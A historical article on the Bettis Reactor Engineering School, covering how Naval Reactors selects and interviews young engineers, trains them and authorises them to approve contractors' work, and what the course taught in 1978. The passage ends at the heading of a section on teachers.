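# The Bettis Reactor Engineering School and government-directed training of naval nuclear engineers

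## Why Naval Reactors began to train its own engineers

The Bettis Reactor Engineering School is a graduate-level course in nuclear reactor design, taught at the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory near Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. Its students are junior engineers of Naval Reactors, the joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy that is responsible for every reactor in the American fleet. The course lasted six months around 1980, the time of the earliest dated account. A private company runs the laboratory under contract, and engineers who attend the school go on to approve or reject that company's work.

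The school attracts interest because of the naval reactor programme's safety record. *History of Naval Reactors*, a web history kept by the private Naval Reactors Historical Association, counts more than 7,500 reactor-years of operation and reports no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed public health or safety. *Naval Reactors (NR)*, an undated paper by Steven Krahn, a former engineer at Naval Reactors, suggests that the office's way of choosing and teaching people contributed even more to that record than its well-known attention to detail. Public evidence for this is thin and comes mostly from insiders. The association lists Krahn's paper among its references and follows it closely on training, so agreement between the two adds little independent evidence.

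### The office and its two laboratories

Naval Reactors grew out of two offices headed by Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineering officer. In August 1948 the Navy's Bureau of Ships set up a nuclear propulsion branch under Rickover, then a captain. Early in 1949 he also took charge of a matching branch at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled reactor development and whose duties later passed to the Department of Energy. He held both posts until he retired in January 1982. The next day, according to NR-HA, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which formalized the arrangement. The office is responsible for reactors from the first design through construction, operation and refuelling to the disposal of the spent fuel and the reactor compartment.

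Two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, do most of the design work. Westinghouse bought the Bettis site, once Pittsburgh's first airfield, and began naval work there in 1948, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory*. Bettis later led the design of the plant for USS Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine. The Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, near Schenectady, New York, began with General Electric's request for a nuclear laboratory in return for running the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Knolls came under Naval Reactors in stages between 1950 and 1955, according to Bovey's *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*.

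The government owns both laboratories, but a company operates them under contract, employing the scientists and engineers, managing the daily work and answering for the results. The Krell Institute's undated page *Naval Nuclear Laboratory-Bettis* lists Bechtel as the operator of Bettis and Lockheed Martin as the operator of Knolls. By May 2024 both were part of a single Naval Nuclear Laboratory, which had nearly 7,000 employees across its sites and was operated by Fluor Marine Propulsion, a subsidiary of the engineering company Fluor. Bettis has therefore had at least three corporate operators, while its customer has stayed the same. It would be awkward for a programme to depend on a company that may lose the contract for its only deep understanding of reactor safety, although no source gives this as a reason for the government's own training.

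### Technical direction and management oversight

In 2004 the Naval Reactors Facility, an Idaho site that examines spent naval fuel, said its operator worked under contract with the naval programme and under the programme's "direct supervision". Government offices supervise contractors in quite different ways, and the training of naval engineers cannot be understood without knowing how Naval Reactors chose to supervise its own.

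Krahn calls this approach "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" he attributes to the rest of the Department of Energy. If a laboratory proposes a new alloy to clad uranium fuel, an office practising management oversight asks whether the laboratory followed its review procedure, kept to its budget and has a sound quality programme. An office practising technical direction asks how the alloy behaves in hot water under intense radiation, and whether the test results support the laboratory's answer. It also sets the standard the alloy must meet and approves the detailed specification before anyone manufactures the part.

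Fuel cladding raised questions of this kind. Naval Reactors chose zirconium for the cladding in 1947, on early evidence. Tests on a later zirconium alloy showed that it tended to absorb hydrogen from the cooling water, and further research found that the alloy's nickel made this worse. Bovey uses the episode to show how research and engineering contributed to each other. It also shows what a government engineer had to understand to form his own view.

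If the people who approve a proposal know less than the people who wrote it, they can only accept it on trust or refuse it blindly. Krahn reports that Naval Reactors believed its staff had to be comparable to the contractors' best technical people. Otherwise the office would rely too heavily on the contractors' recommendations and be unable to identify a laboratory's weaknesses or make the laboratory correct them. According to a statement of doctrine that Bovey reproduces, on the government as a "demanding customer", a contractor also feels less pressure to do excellent work when the customer cannot tell it from adequate work.

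The same doctrine includes a warning against solving the contractor's problems. Good engineers like to solve problems, but a government engineer who does this takes over work that the contractor is paid to do and hides the contractor's weakness. Bovey compares the government engineer to an orchestra conductor, who decides what everyone plays but does not show the violinist how to hold the bow. Naval Reactors also kept its own engineers at the contractors' sites, and they worked under a similar rule. Duncan (1990), in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, a history prepared for the Department of Energy, writes that these field representatives had to tell a contractor what was wrong but could not tell him what to do about it. He does not present this as easy.

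Headquarters was small for the job. By 1959 it had about 120 scientists and engineers, on Bovey's figures, and the laboratories they directed employed about 2,000. Each government engineer had to judge the work of some sixteen or seventeen contractor engineers, not counting those at the shipyards and equipment makers. The early headquarters had no drawing boards or test equipment. *Nuclear Navy*, by the government historians Hewlett and Duncan (1974), describes its task as directing the contractors' work so that data and equipment arrived on time and in a usable form, and reports that Rickover thought this a job for engineers rather than administrators. As a junior officer he had served under superiors who decided technical matters they did not understand. He therefore ran rough meetings in his own office, so that a junior with the better argument would not give way to rank.

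Alvin Radkowsky, a physicist on his staff, had the kind of expertise the office wanted. Radkowsky spent a year at Argonne, the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor laboratory near Chicago, and returned able to work as an equal with any physicist in the project. Hewlett and Duncan credit him with several new design principles for water-cooled reactors. Few government supervisors could have matched his expertise, and the office could not count on finding many people who already had it.

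Krahn wrote to persuade the Department of Energy to adopt practices from Naval Reactors. He offers the programme's success as support, but does not compare similar projects under the two kinds of supervision. The dependence argument is persuasive in showing that technical direction cannot work without expert government staff, but it does not establish whether technical direction produces safer reactors.

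### Oak Ridge and MIT

An office that wanted reactor engineers in 1946 could not hire them, because the wartime bomb project had created the field in secret. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, little of it had reached the published literature or college classrooms. In June of that year, the Navy sent five officers, including Rickover, and three civilians to the laboratory, then called Clinton Laboratories, to find out whether a reactor could propel a ship.

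The naval group largely taught itself. Each man took a subject, read the project's files on it, questioned the people who had done the work and wrote papers for the others to review. By ORNL's account, Rickover liked to call himself an idiot and asked to be taught like one. The laboratory opened a training school in the same period, and ORNL counts Rickover as its most famous student. But NR-HA's *1953 - Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology Certificate* places his arrival about six months before the school formally opened. Two of the laboratory's staff, Harry Soodak and Edward Campbell, gave the naval group informal lectures, and the school later drew on that material. On this account, the Navy's needs shaped the country's first reactor course before it was formally established.

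Teaching themselves also showed the group how much was still unknown. When Rickover's engineers later reviewed what was on record about water, an ordinary coolant, they were surprised by how little anyone understood about its effects on metals inside a reactor plant. The office commissioned the missing measurements and then sponsored a series of handbooks, beginning with one on liquid metals in 1950. Bovey calls these books the foundation of the whole nuclear industry. So the people who would judge the contractors' designs were also assembling the literature that they and the contractors used.

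Private study could train eight people, but it was not enough for a growing office. A second group of naval engineers studied at Argonne, and others did supervised reading in the Washington office. Rickover then turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had long taught naval architecture and marine engineering to Navy officers. By June 1949 he had persuaded it to add a year of nuclear physics and engineering for engineering duty officers, the Navy's specialists in ship design and repair. Krahn notes that the offer of a graduate education also drew good candidates to the programme.

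Graduates went straight into responsible work. In the summer of 1950, Rickover made Edwin Kintner and John Crawford, who had just finished the course, assistants to the heads of his two main reactor projects, one cooled by liquid metal and the other by pressurised water. Kintner later became project officer for the Nautilus prototype, the land-based plant in Idaho that proved the submarine's design. Hewlett and Duncan record that he supervised the plant's completion.

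MIT served naval officers, but the next school had a wider intake. In March 1950 Naval Reactors and the Oak Ridge laboratory began the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology, founded by Rickover and Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's research director. ORNL's *75 years of science and technology* describes intensive twelve-month programmes in reactor operations and reactor hazard analysis. By Bovey's count, the school had trained more than 100 people from Naval Reactors, the rest of the Navy and the contractors by 1956. It closed in 1965, after nearly 1,000 people had graduated and universities had begun to build their own nuclear engineering courses.

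At Oak Ridge, government engineers took the same course as the contractor engineers they would later supervise, while the basic designs were still undecided. Nobody seems to have recorded whether the two groups worked together better afterwards. Mixed classes did not become the rule for the laboratories. From the early 1950s, Bovey writes, each contractor chose and educated its own staff, while Naval Reactors assessed the results and demanded the replacement of people it found inadequate.

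### A separate path for operators

The sailors who run a submarine's reactor have a different job from the engineers who approve its design, and they also needed training. The first crew of Nautilus reported to Bettis for training in July 1952, according to the Navy's own account, the Naval Nuclear Power Training Command's *History*. NR-HA puts the start in 1951, but the Navy's date is more exact and falls a month after the ship's keel was laid. Engineers from the laboratories did most of the teaching, since no one else knew the plant, and Rickover and his senior staff watched each man's progress. The prototype first sustained a chain reaction in March 1953, so the crew began studying this type of power plant before one had ever run.

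This kind of personal tuition was enough for one or two ships, but the Navy needed a school once it planned for a fleet. In January 1956 it opened the first formal Nuclear Power School course at New London, Connecticut, as a pilot for six officers and fourteen enlisted men. The school has moved several times and is now in Charleston, South Carolina. Students spend about six months on theory and then about six months at a working reactor, where they qualify on the stations they will man at sea. The Naval Nuclear Power Training Command reports that over 142,000 operators have been trained to date.

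Nuclear Power School and the Bettis school both go back to Rickover and teach reactor physics to young recruits of the same programme, but they prepare people for different kinds of decision. An officer at sea may have minutes to deal with a failing plant and, under radio silence, cannot ask anyone ashore. He has to know one plant thoroughly, including the duties of every sailor under him. A headquarters engineer does not normally operate a plant. He has time to consult colleagues, but a letter he approves can change a specification or a procedure on many ships at once, and the laboratory that receives it may know more than he does about the component. NR-HA accordingly describes the aim of headquarters training as teaching engineers to judge contractors' recommendations independently. The headquarters staff has several hundred engineers and scientists, while well over a hundred thousand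 people have trained as operators since the programme began.

### The origin of the Bettis school

By the mid-1950s, a naval engineer bound for headquarters could study at MIT or Oak Ridge, and operators would soon have their own school. The office's later decision to set up a course at Bettis had to do with a change in whom it hired.

Rickover's first engineers were mostly experienced naval officers. The Navy moved its officers to a new post every three or four years, which Rickover considered too short a time to master nuclear work. He won extensions for his officers, but staying ruined their chances of promotion because the Navy rewarded officers for holding a variety of posts. Some resigned their commissions and stayed as civilians, while others left. The office still lacked a steady supply of engineers, so it began to look for people at the start of their careers. According to Duncan,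 in 1957 Rickover asked the professors who ran naval officer training at the best universities to name their strongest students, and he took nineteen or twenty of about two dozen.

By the start of the 1960s, headquarters had almost stopped hiring experienced people from outside. Krahn presents this as a deliberate choice, based on the view that a technically strong organisation does better to train its next generation than to hire it. But a new graduate in mechanical engineering, however bright, was not equipped to challenge a laboratory physicist with fifteen years' experience in reactor design. Krahn says the office recognised this gap and built a full education programme to close it, with the Bettis school as the main academic part.

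Neither he nor NR-HA gives the school's opening date. The index of Hewlett and Duncan's history, which runs to 1962, lists the training of the Nautilus crew under Bettis but no engineering school. This is weak evidence, since an index can omit a small course. The earliest dated description appears to be Duncan's chapter on Naval Reactors around 1980, and by then the school was an established part of every new engineer's first years. A founding in the 1960s would fit the turn to new graduates and the closure of the Oak Ridge school in 1965, but it remains a guess because no source connects the two schools.

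Bettis was an understandable choice. MIT and Oak Ridge could teach reactor engineering in general, but much of what a naval engineer had to judge was secret, and the people who knew it best worked for the contractors. Bettis had also been teaching government personnel since the Nautilus crew arrived in 1952. Naval Reactors wanted its engineers to depend less on contractors, but it relied on a contractor's laboratory to train them.

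It is hard to establish from public sources how far the school carries on today. NR-HA's history, updated since January 2024, states in the present tense that headquarters engineers share a background of postgraduate courses from Bettis. But it gives Rickover's last testimony to Congress, in 1982, as the source for anything not attributed elsewhere, which includes the sentence about Bettis. That sentence may well describe the office that Rickover was leaving.

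## How an engineer is selected, trained and authorised to approve work

The Bettis school was still in use in early 2024. Maxfield (2024), in *Shipyard hosts Naval Reactors employees during two-week orientation program for new engineers*, a news report from the Navy's Puget Sound shipyard, describes a visit that February by five headquarters engineers who had recently finished the course. Engineers often enter the programme while still at university, and those who stay after the course are eventually authorised to approve contractors' proposals for the government. The Navy publishes the entry rules and an outline of the training. Much less is public about how the office decides which engineers may approve work, and nearly all of it comes from Krahn and from a NASA team that studied the office in 2003.

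### Recruitment

Around 1980, candidates for headquarters came mainly through the Navy's reserve officer training corps at the better universities and its nuclear officer candidate programme, which was open to students at any college. According to Duncan, applicants needed a technical degree from a reputable school. Krahn gives a stricter standard, requiring them to be in the top ten percent of their class. Rickover took only volunteers, but a strong candidate who had not volunteered got a special briefing and a chance to change his mind.

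The U.S. Navy's *Program Authorization 100B* (2025) sets out the current entry rules. A candidate must be a US citizen, between 19 and 29 years old on becoming an officer, who has or is working towards a technical degree. Candidates need at least a B in every technical course, including a year of calculus and a year of calculus-based physics. A Navy personnel office can raise the age limit to 40 in individual cases, but only the director of Naval Reactors can excuse someone from the calculus or physics. The rules do not mention class rank, but this is poor evidence that the old standard has slipped, because they cover only who can apply, and the interviews that follow may be far more selective.

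Duncan lists three exceptions to Rickover's rule against hiring experienced outsiders. One was a physicist who had held responsible positions in the programme while working for a contractor. The others were a lawyer hired to handle a complicated legal problem and a State Department man who handled some of the international work. Krahn adds that even the mathematics teachers at Nuclear Power School had to be recent graduates, and that Rickover interviewed them too.

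The preference for beginners outlasted Rickover. Admiral Bowman, his third successor as director, testified to the House Science Committee in October 2003 that nearly all his headquarters staff had come straight from college (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). Bowman's section heads, the senior managers who reported to him, had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme. A new engineer therefore learns the work from people who learned it in the same office. This must help keep judgments consistent, but it also means that few of the teachers have seen another organisation do the job differently, which neither Krahn nor Bowman treats as a drawback.

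### The interviews

A candidate for headquarters has separate interviews with three senior engineers and then one with the director. Krahn describes the first three as largely technical. The interviewers come from different divisions of the office and know the candidate's college, class standing and grades, but have no set list of questions. They may ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics, and they may also ask about hobbies or world affairs. Krahn says that they value intelligence, forcefulness and common sense most. Forcefulness matters because the engineer will have to turn down proposals from contractor engineers with far more experience.

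Duncan describes in more detail how the office interviewed officers bound for the ships, who went through the same sequence around 1980. Each technical interview lasted about twenty minutes. The interviewer used a colleague's office so that his own telephone would not interrupt them, and afterwards he wrote down his questions, his opinion of the candidate and his recommendation. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Reactors Engineer*, a recruiting brochure posted in March 2018, describes a technical stage of 30 to 40 minutes with two to four major questions per interview, most of them on calculus and physics.

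Rickover had the three written appraisals in front of him when the candidate came in. By Duncan's account, he left academic knowledge to the earlier interviewers and wanted to see whether the candidate could grasp an unexpected situation and answer a question directly. A midshipman who explained his low class standing with "No excuse, sir" provoked a tirade because he had not answered the question. Admitting to laziness would have been a better answer. Rickover sent candidates who stubbornly defended an illogical position to another room to think again, and a few went through three or four sessions. Duncan estimates that about half the interviews were rough. Rickover occasionally accepted someone his engineers would have rejected, or refused someone they wanted.

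The foreword to Duncan's book, by a submarine officer who had known Rickover since the 1940s, is much harsher. He calls the interviews legendary for their "invective, unfairness, and personal destructiveness" and believes that Rickover meant them only to establish his dominance from the start. As evidence, he notes that nuclear engineering seldom came up, and that the candidates had already passed the staff interviews and had plenty of quiet coaching. He writes, "Those accepted were top caliber, as were those he rejected." Krahn presents the interviews as one of the most important parts of selection and mentions none of this.

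Duncan's account and the foreword largely agree on what happened in Rickover's interviews but differ on his motive. The foreword's remark about the rejected candidates matters more than his motive for judging the method. If they were as good as those he accepted, the technical interviews had already identified the suitable candidates, and his own interview added little except fear. Tracing the later careers of the people he rejected could test this, but nobody appears to have done so. Both accounts mainly concern future ship's officers, and candidates for headquarters may have had a different experience.

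The director still decided in person in 2003, when Bowman said he conducted the interviews himself. The 2018 brochure describes a milder meeting, in which the admiral reads the transcript and technical evaluations and then assesses the candidate's communication skills, interests and motivation, though a recruiting brochure would be unlikely to mention tirades.

A student who is selected can receive Navy pay before graduating. As of May 2025, the U.S. Navy's web page *Naval Reactors Engineer* (distinct from the brochure of the same title) listed pay of more than $4,000 a month for up to eighteen months. Under the 2025 rules, the Navy reviews the student's transcript after every term and can drop anyone who falls below the academic requirements, provided Naval Reactors agrees.

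### The first months at headquarters

After graduation, the new officer spends five weeks at a general officer school in Newport, Rhode Island, and then reports to Washington. Around 1980, Rickover's deputy director chose the first assignment, trying to match the recruit's background to the technical sections' needs. He never assigned a newcomer to a project officer, who coordinates all the technical work for one class of ship, because a beginner who did not yet know the parts of that work had nothing to contribute.

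For six months to a year the recruit learned on the job, and during that time he took a ten-week course at headquarters. Duncan lists the subjects:

- nuclear reactions and reactor physics
- reactor-plant operations
- core materials, and core design and construction
- electrical power and instrumentation systems
- primary and secondary fluid systems
- water chemistry control and radiological control
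- reactor protection and safety

Much of the course covered what the Navy's existing plants contained and how crews ran them. The teachers came from the technical sections, so recruits learned about each system from people who dealt with its problems every week. Rickover allowed only qualified people to teach. The students did homework and sat examinations. According to Krahn, the course was meant to familiarise them with the technology and prepare them for later study, and they had to complete it in their first six months.

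According to the Navy's web page of May 2025, instruction at headquarters lasts nine weeks, almost the same as in 1980. The page does not list the subjects, so the content may have changed a good deal.

The recruit then went to Bettis. Roughly halfway through the course, he could state which job he wanted at headquarters, but Rickover decided according to what the divisions needed. Project officers could now receive new people. Some graduates returned to their first section, but more often they moved to another to broaden their experience. James Vaughan, who made his career in the office, headed four sections in turn: valves, chemistry and radiation control, fuels and materials, and primary components. He then became Rickover's deputy director.

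### The prototype and the shipyard

The office also wants its engineers to have spent time at a working reactor. Krahn describes three weeks of shift work at a prototype, to give engineers a feel for how a reactor behaves in operation. In Bowman's time the visit lasted two weeks and also covered the training of the sailors there. Bowman told Congress that time at a real plant, rather than a simulation or slide presentation, taught his staff that their work directly affects sailors' lives. According to Duncan, Rickover had complained to his section heads that the younger men often forgot that sailors, not engineers, would run the plants.

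The shipyard visit shows engineers how a yard carries out the work that headquarters regulates. Five engineers spent two weeks at Puget Sound in February 2024. They toured ships with the project managers, heard from the heads of the engineering departments, watched demonstrations of the work and tried some of it themselves. Curtis Wright, who arranged the tour, told Maxfield that he wanted them to understand what a public shipyard can do, since they would be dealing with the yards from headquarters. Two weeks is hardly enough to become competent at the work, and Maxfield mentions no examination at the end.

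### The sequence as different sources give it

Published accounts agree on the main steps but differ on their order and length. The table lists the accounts by date. It includes the U.S. Navy's *Naval Reactors Engineer* as archived in September 2012, an earlier version of the recruiting text, and NASA (2003), a joint report with the Navy on the office's safety methods. Krahn names Westinghouse as the operator of Bettis, so his undated paper describes a period before July 2003, by which time Bechtel had taken over.

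| Source and date | Before the Bettis school | Bettis school | After the Bettis school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan, about 1980 | Six months to a year at headquarters, including a ten-week course | Six months | Assignment to a technical section or project officer |
| Krahn, before July 2003 | Six to twelve months at headquarters, including an introductory course | Length not given | Three weeks at a prototype, then two weeks at a shipyard |
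| NASA, July 2003 | Basic reactor course | Six months | A further training series |
| Bowman, October 2003 | Introductory course over several months, then two weeks at a training reactor | Six months | Three weeks at a shipyard, then a post with six months of seminars |
| U.S. Navy, September 2012, and U.S. Navy, March 2018 | Four to five months at headquarters, then two weeks at a prototype | Six months | Staff assignment |
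| Maxfield, March 2024 | About a year in the programme | Five months | Two weeks at a shipyard; visits to prototypes and the Idaho facility at an unstated point |
| U.S. Navy, May 2025 | Five weeks at officer school, nine weeks at headquarters, two weeks at a training unit | Six months | About three weeks at a shipyard, then a junior post with six months of further education |

The clearest change is in the timing of the prototype visit. Krahn puts it after Bettis, while Bowman and the later Navy texts put it before. In the newer order, students see a plant running before they study how to design one. That seems sensible, although none of these sources explains the change.

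Sources appear to differ on how long engineers spend in the programme before Bettis. The Navy's web page of 2025 lists only eleven weeks of instruction between officer school and Bettis. In 2024 Ben Alford, an assistant to the Naval Reactors representative at Puget Sound, told Maxfield that engineers enter the training programme about a year after joining, which is closer to the pattern of 1980. Both could be right if engineers work in a section while they wait for the next class, because the web page leaves out ordinary work.

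Alford also gave the length of the Bettis course as five months, and his figure is probably more accurate for 2024. The recruiting texts have repeated "six months" since at least 2012, and the Navy does not seem to edit them closely. For example, a recruiting flyer from U.S. Navy (2025) places the Bettis school in Washington, DC, and gives the length of the headquarters post as five years in one paragraph and four in the next.

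### From certificate to signature

A student who passed the final examination at Bettis around 1980 received a certificate, which some local universities accepted as credit towards a graduate degree. The Naval Postgraduate School now grants credit for the course towards a master's degree, according to its catalogue entry *Naval Reactors-Mechanical/Electrical Engineering Program* as it stood in June 2026. Graduates also earn a Navy subspecialty code that records their training in reactor design, and they have met Naval Reactors' educational requirements. These qualifications record what an engineer has studied. Superiors grant permission to approve a contractor's work separately, after they have seen how the engineer handles real proposals.

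NASA's 2003 report describes how headquarters answers a proposal. If a laboratory wants to change the procedure for maintaining a valve, for example, its staff must write the recommendation without first finding out what headquarters would accept, and they must include any dissenting opinions. The recommendation goes to the "cognizant engineer", the headquarters engineer responsible for that equipment, who belongs to the lowest of the office's four levels. This engineer sends it to other interested sections for comment, consults more experienced colleagues and often goes back to the laboratory with questions. The engineer then approves the change, approves it with comments or refuses it, and writes the reply.

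Before the reply goes out, its author lists the engineers in other fields who must agree to it. Each considers whether the action is sound in his own field and suitable as a whole. The director receives a copy on pink paper at the same stage and can put the reply on hold. If a reviewer and the author cannot settle a disagreement, their section heads may step in. If that fails, the reviewer writes a dissent and the director decides. When a change would substantially alter what sailors do, a section that includes officers from the fleet also reviews it. The laboratory is still expected to object if it thinks the final answer is wrong.

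NASA found that an engineer's letter approving a proposal rarely went out without anyone else's agreement. But the engineer decides which colleagues need to see the letter, and one who does not realise that a new valve material could affect the water chemistry may not think of asking the chemists. Project officers and others can ask for more colleagues to be added, which gives some protection against a beginner's oversight.

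Around 1980, Rickover reviewed his engineers' mistakes at his infrequent meetings with the section heads. Duncan describes two that an engineer could make even after passing every examination in reactor physics. Young engineers too often proposed changing a specification or procedure without understanding why it existed. Others, pressed for time, reached a proposed agreement with a contractor before Rickover had considered the matter.

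Krahn calls the permission to approve proposals "signature authority" and ranks it as the second-to-last qualification for a headquarters engineer. It has several levels of differing importance. Before they get this authority, junior engineers receive assignments chosen to develop them. Senior engineers review their work and examine them on the principles behind it and on how their decisions would affect the fleet. Krahn says common sense counts for almost as much as technical background.

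Much of the evidence for these reviews probably comes from the letters engineers draft. In 1980 young engineers drafted most of the office's correspondence, and no section chief could intercept or alter the pink copies that went to Rickover each working day. Duncan calls the pinks an excellent training device. They also let Rickover see directly how a junior engineer reasoned before that engineer had the authority to decide anything.

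Krahn claims that the office observes and reviews its own engineers as comprehensively as the Navy does its reactor operators at sea. He argues that it should, because a bad decision at headquarters can affect safety as much as a bad one at the controls. The evidence for the operators is better. Krahn and Duncan both report that roughly ten percent of trainees fail the operators' course. Krahn gives no failure rate for headquarters engineers, does not define the levels of signature authority and does not say how long engineers usually take to earn that authority.

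A junior engineer's final test is the first tour of duty, which Krahn describes as a trial period of two to five years. Engineers who struggle get help, but the office does not ask them to stay on if they still cannot do the job. It moves those who run into trouble later in their careers to work they can manage, or removes them. By 2003, according to NASA, the commitment was five years, after which the office assessed each person and offered the best a choice between remaining as naval officers and becoming civilian employees.

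The 2025 rules also set a five-year period, counted from the day the engineer becomes an officer. Under the Navy's May 2025 timetable, officer school and the training steps take about 45 weeks, and the further education takes another six months. That leaves a little over three and a half years after the formal programme for superiors to judge the engineer's work. Some people left before their work was judged in this way. Duncan writes that the pace exhausted them and that a few left bitter.

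### Field representatives

Some engineers who have proved themselves at headquarters go on to represent it at a contractor's site. Rickover had seventeen field offices around 1980. The two largest, with 68 people in Pittsburgh and 61 in Schenectady, monitored the two laboratories. Most of the others were much smaller. NASA counted about 240 people in the field in 2003, when headquarters had about 380.

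Krahn describes the job as highly sought after. Candidates needed an outstanding record in one speciality, an interest in the wider programme, and the intelligence and forcefulness that interviewers had sought years earlier. Those selected first spent time with all the important divisions at headquarters, then served one to two years as assistants in a field office. During that time they completed a qualification programme written for the site, which combined self-study, courses and supervised work, and took regular written and oral examinations. Finally, they needed the endorsement of the field representative in charge before headquarters would consider them for a field office of their own.

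Even an experienced engineer with a strong record had to qualify again for a particular place. One reason may be that the job required independence as much as engineering skill. A shipyard representative spent his days among people who could offer reasonable explanations for every delay. Duncan says that a representative naturally tended to become part of his surroundings, and that Rickover watched for the slightest sign of this. Rickover did not allow representatives or their families to socialise with the contractor's people.

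The reporting rules served the same purpose. The representative had to telephone Rickover on fixed days each week, even with nothing to report, and wrote him a weekly letter. The representative's assistants wrote their own reports, which he could not see until they had signed them. He could add comments or cross out a paragraph he thought minor, but he could not change the wording, and the deleted text had to stay legible. An assistant could therefore tell Rickover about a problem that the representative had missed or preferred to leave out.

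Field assignments were temporary, and someone who did well could expect a senior management job back in Washington. By 1980 most of the senior engineers at Naval Reactors had been field representatives. As a result, many of the people reviewing a young engineer's letters had seen firsthand what happens when a shipyard receives a specification it cannot carry out.

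## The courses, hours and teachers of the Bettis school

Engineers spend about half a year as full-time students at Bettis before they can sign letters for Naval Reactors or represent it at a shipyard. Duncan gives the fullest published description of the course. His chapter covers Naval Reactors around 1980, but he took his account of the school from a curriculum book that its staff wrote in 1978. His figures therefore show what the school planned to teach that year, which may differ a little from what it taught.

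Most recruits had degrees in some branch of engineering, and a few had degrees in science or mathematics. A mechanical engineer might know a lot about pumps and almost nothing about neutrons, yet at headquarters he would have to consider whether a colleague's whole decision was sound, not only the part in his own field. According to NASA, engineers spent six months in residence at Bettis so that they would all have an "equivalent understanding" of nuclear engineering as the naval programme applies it.

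### The subjects

Duncan lists ten subjects but gives only their titles. The uses in the table are inferences from what such courses normally cover.

| Subject in 1978 | What it helps an engineer to check |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a laboratory has set up and solved the equations behind a prediction correctly |
| Applied nuclear physics | Whether a calculation uses the right data on how neutrons behave in fuel, metal and water |
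| Reactor theory | Whether a given core will sustain a chain reaction, and for how long |
| Reactor-plant dynamics, control and safeguards | How power and temperature respond when a pump stops or a control rod moves |
| Radiological fundamentals and shielding design | How much radiation reaches the crew through a given shield |
| Heat transfer and fluid flow | Whether the water removes heat fast enough to keep the fuel cool |
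| Applied structural mechanics | Whether pipes, vessels and supports can withstand pressure, heat and shock |
| Engineering statistics | How much a limited number of tests can prove |
| Integrated reactor-plant development | Whether a change to one system will upset another |
| Reactor and power-plant design | Whether the separate calculations add up to a plant that meets its specification |

The purpose of the course "integrated reactor-plant development" is the hardest to infer from its title. Most of the other courses cover standard subjects for a reactor engineer. They matter to a government engineer because each helps him question a proposal without redoing the laboratory's work.

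Statistics is a simple example. Suppose a laboratory tests twenty valves of a new type, finds no faults and recommends the valve for the fleet. Even if one valve in ten were faulty, a random sample of twenty would have about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of containing no faulty valves. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one valve in twenty is faulty, the laboratory would need to test 59 valves without finding a fault. An engineer who has taken the course can raise this objection even if the laboratory knows far more about valves than he does.

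Heat transfer takes more specialised knowledge. Water cools fuel well as long as it touches the metal surface. If too much heat flows through the surface, a film of steam forms between the metal and the water. Steam carries heat away poorly, so the metal heats up quickly and may fail. An engineer reviewing a proposal to raise a reactor's power, or to pump less water through it, has to find the hottest part of the core, calculate the heat flow there and compare it with the flow at which the film would form. He then has to decide whether the margin is large enough to cover errors in the calculation.

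Students took six weeks of applied nuclear physics before reactor theory, plant dynamics and shielding, which depended on it. The order makes sense for a water-cooled plant. When the water warms, it expands and slows neutrons less effectively, which weakens the chain reaction. NASA mentions this kind of self-regulation as a feature of naval plants. A student who does not understand what slows a neutron cannot predict how strong this effect will be, or tell whether a new core design would weaken it.

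Later lists of subjects are much like the one from 1978. Krahn, describing the course before July 2003, calls it a complete graduate curriculum in nuclear engineering. His list includes materials science and instrumentation and control, neither of which is a separate subject in Duncan's list.

In *Bettis Labs Education as a NR Engineer*, Llewellyon (2012), who had recently won a place at headquarters, asked a forum for nuclear workers what the school taught. An anonymous user listed nine subjects: mathematics, statistics, materials, structures, heat transfer, thermodynamics and fluids, nuclear physics, reactor dynamics, and a design course. Another user mentioned a fairly new course in electrical engineering. Anonymous posts are weak evidence, but the list agrees closely with the named sources.

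Materials may have become a separate course after 1978. Perhaps students in 1978 learned the subject under another title, or relied on the introductory course at headquarters, which already covered core materials. The school is unlikely to have left materials out altogether, since the choice of metal for fuel cladding had caused such difficulty in the programme's first years.

The most recent source, the catalogue of the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, listed five Bettis courses by number as it stood in June 2026. BRES 200 covers mathematics, BRES 340 covers structural mechanics, and BRES 350 covers heat transfer and fluid flow. BRES 360 covers how a reactor responds to changes, along with its control and safeguards. In BRES 370, students design a reactor and its power plant.

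All five have close counterparts in the 1978 list, and two of the titles in the 300 series are identical almost half a century later. The content has presumably changed more than the titles, because engineers now do most reactor calculations on computers far more powerful than those of 1978. The catalogue covers only courses that count towards the Monterey degree, so Bettis may still teach nuclear physics and shielding even though neither is listed. A mechanical engineering department would have less reason to give credit for them.

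### The working week

Total class time in 1978 came to more than 560 hours, excluding conferences and final examinations. Students spent an average of 25 hours a week in class. A course usually met for four to six hours a week, in two-hour sessions, so a student must have taken roughly four to six courses at a time.

At 25 hours a week, 560 hours of classes take 22.4 weeks. Six months is about 26 weeks, leaving three to four weeks for the conferences, final examinations and any holidays. If nuclear physics filled the first six weeks, about sixteen weeks of classes remained for the three subjects that depended on it. Duncan writes that the pace was fast and the work tough, and that the school measured progress by frequent tests. Frequent tests suited this timetable because a student who had not understood the physics by the sixth week would soon be lost in reactor theory.

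The school also required two hours of outside work for every hour of lectures. Duncan does not record how many of the 25 class hours a week were lectures rather than other work, such as the design course. If half were lectures, a student would have had to work 50 hours a week and 1,120 hours over the whole course. If all were lectures, the student would have had to work 75 hours a week and 1,680 hours in total.

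Seventy-five hours is an upper bound on what the timetable required, because at least some of the class time probably went to design work. Some students may have worked longer, since someone with a weak background in physics may have needed more than two hours to prepare for each lecture. A quick student may have needed less. Even the middle of the range is a heavy load to keep up for five months.

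The five-month course that Maxfield reported in 2024 does not necessarily mean that the school had cut a sixth of its teaching. Five months is nearly 22 weeks, or about 540 hours of class at 25 hours a week. The classes of 1978 would almost fit if the school moved the examinations and conferences into the same weeks or made each week slightly longer. None of the accounts since Duncan's gives the number of class hours, so the teaching may have shrunk, grown or stayed the same.

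### Who teaches

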